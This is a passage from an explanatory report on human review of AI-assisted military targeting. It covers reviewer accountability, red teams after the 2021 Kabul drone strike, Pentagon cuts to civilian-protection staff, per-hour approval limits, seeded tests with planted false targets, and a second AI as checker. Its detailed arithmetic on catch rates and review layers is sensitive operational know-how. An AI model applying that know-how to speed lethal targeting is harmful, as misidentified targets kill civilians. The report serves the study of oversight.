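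A signature on a target folder can mean many things. A command could make its meaning clear by having one named officer sign a single statement, such as "this building is in use as a barracks, according to images taken this week". The officer would be responsible only for that statement, not for judging the strike's legality or usefulness, and so could not assume that someone else was checking the building.

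No experiment has tested making a single officer responsible in targeting, and the case for it rests mostly on research into shared responsibility. The Kabul strike shows the problem it is meant to solve. The general who reviewed the strike blamed an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people and found no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). His findings do not show that a single responsible officer would have noticed the mistake.

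The officer would also need to know how certain to be. The Department of Defense inspector general found that the Joint Staff had not set standard levels of certainty for positive identification, the judgment that a target is what the attacker believes it to be. The Joint Staff had standardized the wording in its doctrine, but doctrine is official advice, not an order. The Joint Staff disputed the finding. The inspector general's fuller advisory, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, is classified.

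Keeping one such officer on duty around the clock would take more than four people working 40-hour weeks. The arrangement could also backfire if everyone else stopped thinking about the target's identity. If the officer had 20 seconds per file and no power to stop a strike, others could blame the officer for signing, but the signature wouldn't make the target any safer to approve.

### Accountability for accuracy

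What people are accountable for seems to matter as much as whether they are accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), where students again worked with a fallible computer aid. The experimenters held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for how quickly they responded or how well they tracked the moving target.

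Students who were held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors than those who were not held accountable. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors. This makes sense, because the quickest way to respond is to obey the computer's prompt at once, and tracking a moving target takes attention away from the gauges. A command that judges its staff by how many targets they process each day may encourage the same habits.

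The result may not carry over to professionals, since accountability imposed on airline pilots had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a task closer to targeting, simulated combat identification, with an aid that was 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. If the experimenters divided the students evenly, each group had only 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

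Accountability also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent, and the half who expected to justify their strategy took longer. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that military decision aids could weaken users' sense of moral responsibility. Asking approvers to write down their evidence instead of pressing a button might counteract this, though it would slow them further.

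Commands struggle to hold reviewers accountable for accuracy because they can count approvals every hour but seldom learn which identifications were wrong. If a command punishes only the wrong approvals it discovers, reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. It needs to measure both the false targets they approve and the genuine ones they reject.

### A red team to argue against the target

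A red team is a group whose job is to challenge a plan or a belief. In targeting, its members would look for an innocent explanation of the evidence and ask what would distinguish it from the hostile one. Because objecting is their job, they can do it more easily than a colleague who has to break with the group.

The Pentagon's interest in red teams grew after August 29, 2021, when a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. No software had nominated the target. Officials had intelligence that someone would use a Toyota Corolla in an attack, and they followed one for eight hours. According to CBS News, confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief) led them to see the movements of the driver, an aid worker, as sinister.

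Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and recommended a red team to play devil's advocate about the intelligence. Eight hours would have been long enough for someone to ask where the driver worked, or how ordinary errands would look from above. Said found that better communication might have raised more doubts but may not have prevented the strike, The Truth International reported.

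Said also had more time than a red team would have had. He told reporters that he had studied the data for weeks, while the strike team had hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The footage showed evidence of a child two minutes before the strike. That was too little time for a debate, so someone who noticed the child would have needed a direct line to a person who could call off the strike.

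In the 2022 plan, the Pentagon ordered commands to use red teams against cognitive biases throughout targeting. It proposed two red-team posts at each of eight commands, too few to keep even one person on duty around the clock. It expected to need four posts at each command later, plus four at each subordinate command responsible for strikes. If a proper challenge took two hours, two people working 40-hour weeks could examine 40 targets a week. They would have to choose which targets to challenge, and might miss a false target that looked routine.

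A red team can also become a formality. If it objects to everything, commanders will learn to ignore it, and if it almost never objects, its members may have adopted the group's view. A record of its objections and how many later proved right would help reveal either problem.

### How the Pentagon cut its red teams and civilian-protection staff

The Army reopened a red-team school and held its first course from August to October 2023. It later halted all its work on the plan, including paying for the instructors. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. The cuts were part of the reason, but slow hiring and weak oversight had already delayed the work. The Joint Staff disagreed and said that one objective, setting up a steering committee, had been complete since December 2024.

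The plan's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that September, according to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90 percent of the mission across the military was gone by March 2026. Central Command cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled a few posts to help with the war in Iran.

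*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the center still had nine staff in July and that officials said they were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. Just Security notes that Defense Secretary Hegseth could not abolish the center outright because Congress had required it by law.

Hegseth made the cuts against the advice of his commanders. He had given them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small central office, or end the program. According to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), every commander opposed the cuts, and they told him the program helped them do their jobs. In August, Rose and Allam reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) that the Pentagon might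 restore part of the program.

The commanders' support carries some weight because extra checks would slow them down, but it is an opinion rather than a measurement. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures to evaluate the plan's effect. The Pentagon did not agree to do so. According to the center's annual report, Central Command put red-team analysts into the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, a campaign of strikes in Yemen. The report does not give the number of targets they challenged or how often they were right.

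Casualty counts can't measure the quality of review, because more strikes could kill more civilians even if that quality stayed the same. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but US forces also carried out many more strikes. In Somalia alone, the number rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of President Trump's second term, ProPublica reports.

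### Limiting approvals per hour

A limit on approvals would guarantee reviewers some time for each file, but it would slow the process. If a proper identity check takes 15 minutes, reviewing the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked would take 9,250 hours. Fifty reviewers working eight hours a day would need about 23 days, compared with about half a day at 20 seconds a name.

Such limits have only indirect support, such as the pilots' wrong diagnoses under time pressure. A Tech Policy Press commentary argues that deadlines and productivity targets turn careful scrutiny into routine acceptance, but it does not measure the effect of a limit. No published experiment seems to have tested different limits with people who approve targets.

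More time does not guarantee more attention, either, as the circuit-board experiment suggested. Reviewers who trust the software could open a file, wait until the minimum time had passed and approve it. A command could also get around the limit by adding untrained reviewers, or suspend the limit during the first days of a war, when the number of targets is greatest. Limits are therefore most useful for giving reviewers time to make other checks, and a command still has to find out whether they are making them.

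### Testing reviewers with known false cases

Airports have a way to find out. While a screener watches X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb. The screener is supposed to report it, and the software then reveals that the threat was not real and records whether the screener noticed. This is a seeded test, in which known false cases are mixed into ordinary work. (In targeting, the planted item would be a harmless place or person with a convincing but false military label.)

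Suppose a reviewer rejects 30 of 50 seeded targets. The estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is about 14 points either way, so the true rate is probably between 46 and 74 percent. With 200 seeded targets, the margin would shrink to about 7 points.

A command can use the catch rate to work out how many nominations each layer ought to reject. The table below assumes that 10 percent of 1,000 nominations are false, that each layer independently catches 60 percent of the false ones it receives, and that nobody rejects a genuine target:

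| Layer | Nominations received | False ones among them | Rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Second | 940 | 40 | 24 | 2.6% |
| Third | 916 | 16 | about 10 | 1.0% |

Even if all reviewers are equally careful, the expected rejection rate falls at each layer because fewer false targets remain. A lower rejection rate at the second layer does not necessarily mean that its reviewers are less careful.

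A rate far below these figures is harder to interpret. Suppose the first layer rejects only 1 percent of nominations. The software may be better than expected, with about 17 false nominations in 1,000, of which reviewers catch ten and miss seven. Or there may still be 100 false nominations, of which reviewers catch ten and miss 90. The rejection records would look the same in both cases. In a test seeded with 50 false targets, reviewers would catch about 30 in the first case and about five in the second. Reinvestigating a sample of approved targets could also help, but it would take longer and might repeat the original error if investigators used the same data.

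Skitka's flight simulations were in effect seeded tests, with six planted wrong instructions for each student. Six per student is enough to reveal a problem across a group but too few to judge one person. Someone who catches 60 percent of errors in the long run would catch two or fewer out of six about 18 percent of the time.

Seeded tests can provide the individual feedback that improved checking in the Berlin experiments. They can also mislead in several ways:

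- Reviewers may learn to recognize the seeded files, especially if someone has made them in a hurry. Real past misidentifications would make better material than invented ones.
- A reviewer who rejects everything would score 100 percent, so testers also need to include targets they know to be genuine.
- Seeding makes false targets more common, which can itself improve detection. In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people missed 7 percent of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30 percent of those that appeared in one image in 100.
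- Testers can only plant errors they have thought of, so a good score says little about a new kind of mistake.

The most serious risk is that a planted target could lead to a real attack, because its file might contain the coordinates of a real building. Airport screening doesn't carry this risk because the planted gun exists only on a screen. The command would need software that blocks every planted file from reaching the people who launch weapons, and would have to test that software before using it. Adding 50 planted files to 1,000 real ones would also increase the reviewers' load by 5 percent, and preparing the files would take additional time.

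### Could a second AI do the checking?

An AI reviewer could read every file without getting tired or deferring to a general. It could also compare a target with new images, maps and public listings far faster than a person could. The updated Maven software now makes such comparisons. The civilian protection center built an AI assistant for staff who study civilian surroundings. In an Army exercise, it helped them cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 percent. The center did not report whether the information was as accurate as before.

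The second AI will repeat the first one's errors if it relies on the same outdated database. It may also repeat them if the two learned from similar data or if it reads the first AI's explanation before judging. Buying the second system from another company may not prevent this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

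Seeded tests can measure how often two AI systems miss the same false targets, because an AI can work through thousands of cases without delaying the review of real targets. Suppose each system misses 400 of 1,000 false targets. Both will miss about 160 of the same ones if their errors are independent, and the same 400 if the second system adds nothing. A command could compare several pairs of systems, choose the pair with the fewest shared misses, and repeat the test after every update.

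False alarms limit how useful even a fairly independent AI would be. Suppose it flags 60 percent of false nominations and 5 percent of genuine ones. If 10 percent of nominations are false, it will raise 105 alerts per 1,000 nominations, and 60 of them will be right. If only 1 percent are false, it will raise about 55 alerts, and only six will be right. Analysts who find that about nine alerts in ten are mistaken will be tempted to dismiss the correct ones too.

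A safer design would let the second AI's objection pause a strike but would not treat the absence of an objection as approval. People may still relax when no alert appears, and they may be persuaded when the two systems agree, even if both are wrong. So the human reviewer would still need to identify the target before seeing either system's answer.

### When delay and rejected targets cost lives

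Critics of extra review point out that delaying a strike can also lead to deaths. A missile launcher that escapes while analysts argue may fire on a city or a barracks. ProPublica reports the objection that the law of war and existing procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly. The officials in Kabul had reason to fear delay. A suicide bomber had attacked the airport days earlier, crowds were still trying to get in, and officials were receiving many warnings of further attacks. If the Corolla had carried a bomb, waiting could have been disastrous.

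Wrong rejections can easily outnumber the errors that a reviewer catches. In the example above, the second layer stops 24 false targets. If it also wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 900 genuine ones, it turns away 45. The second layer is then worthwhile only if striking a false target is at least about twice as bad as losing a genuine one. A reviewer who often rejects genuine targets becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If only 1 percent of the original nominations were false, the second layer would stop two or three false targets and turn away about 50 genuine ones, so striking a false target would have to be about 20 times as bad as losing a genuine one.

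This calculation wrongly counts many rejected targets as lost. Reviewers can send the file on a building back for a newer image and approve it the next day, but they may have only minutes to decide about a truck that is about to launch a missile. The harm from delay is therefore a good argument for fewer checks on urgent targets, but a weak one for rushing through a list of fixed sites.

Mistaken strikes also hurt military operations. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties. They warned that cutting the civilian-protection program raised the risk of longer wars, failed strikes and damage to alliances. A commander deciding how much review to require has to consider those losses along with the targets that escape.
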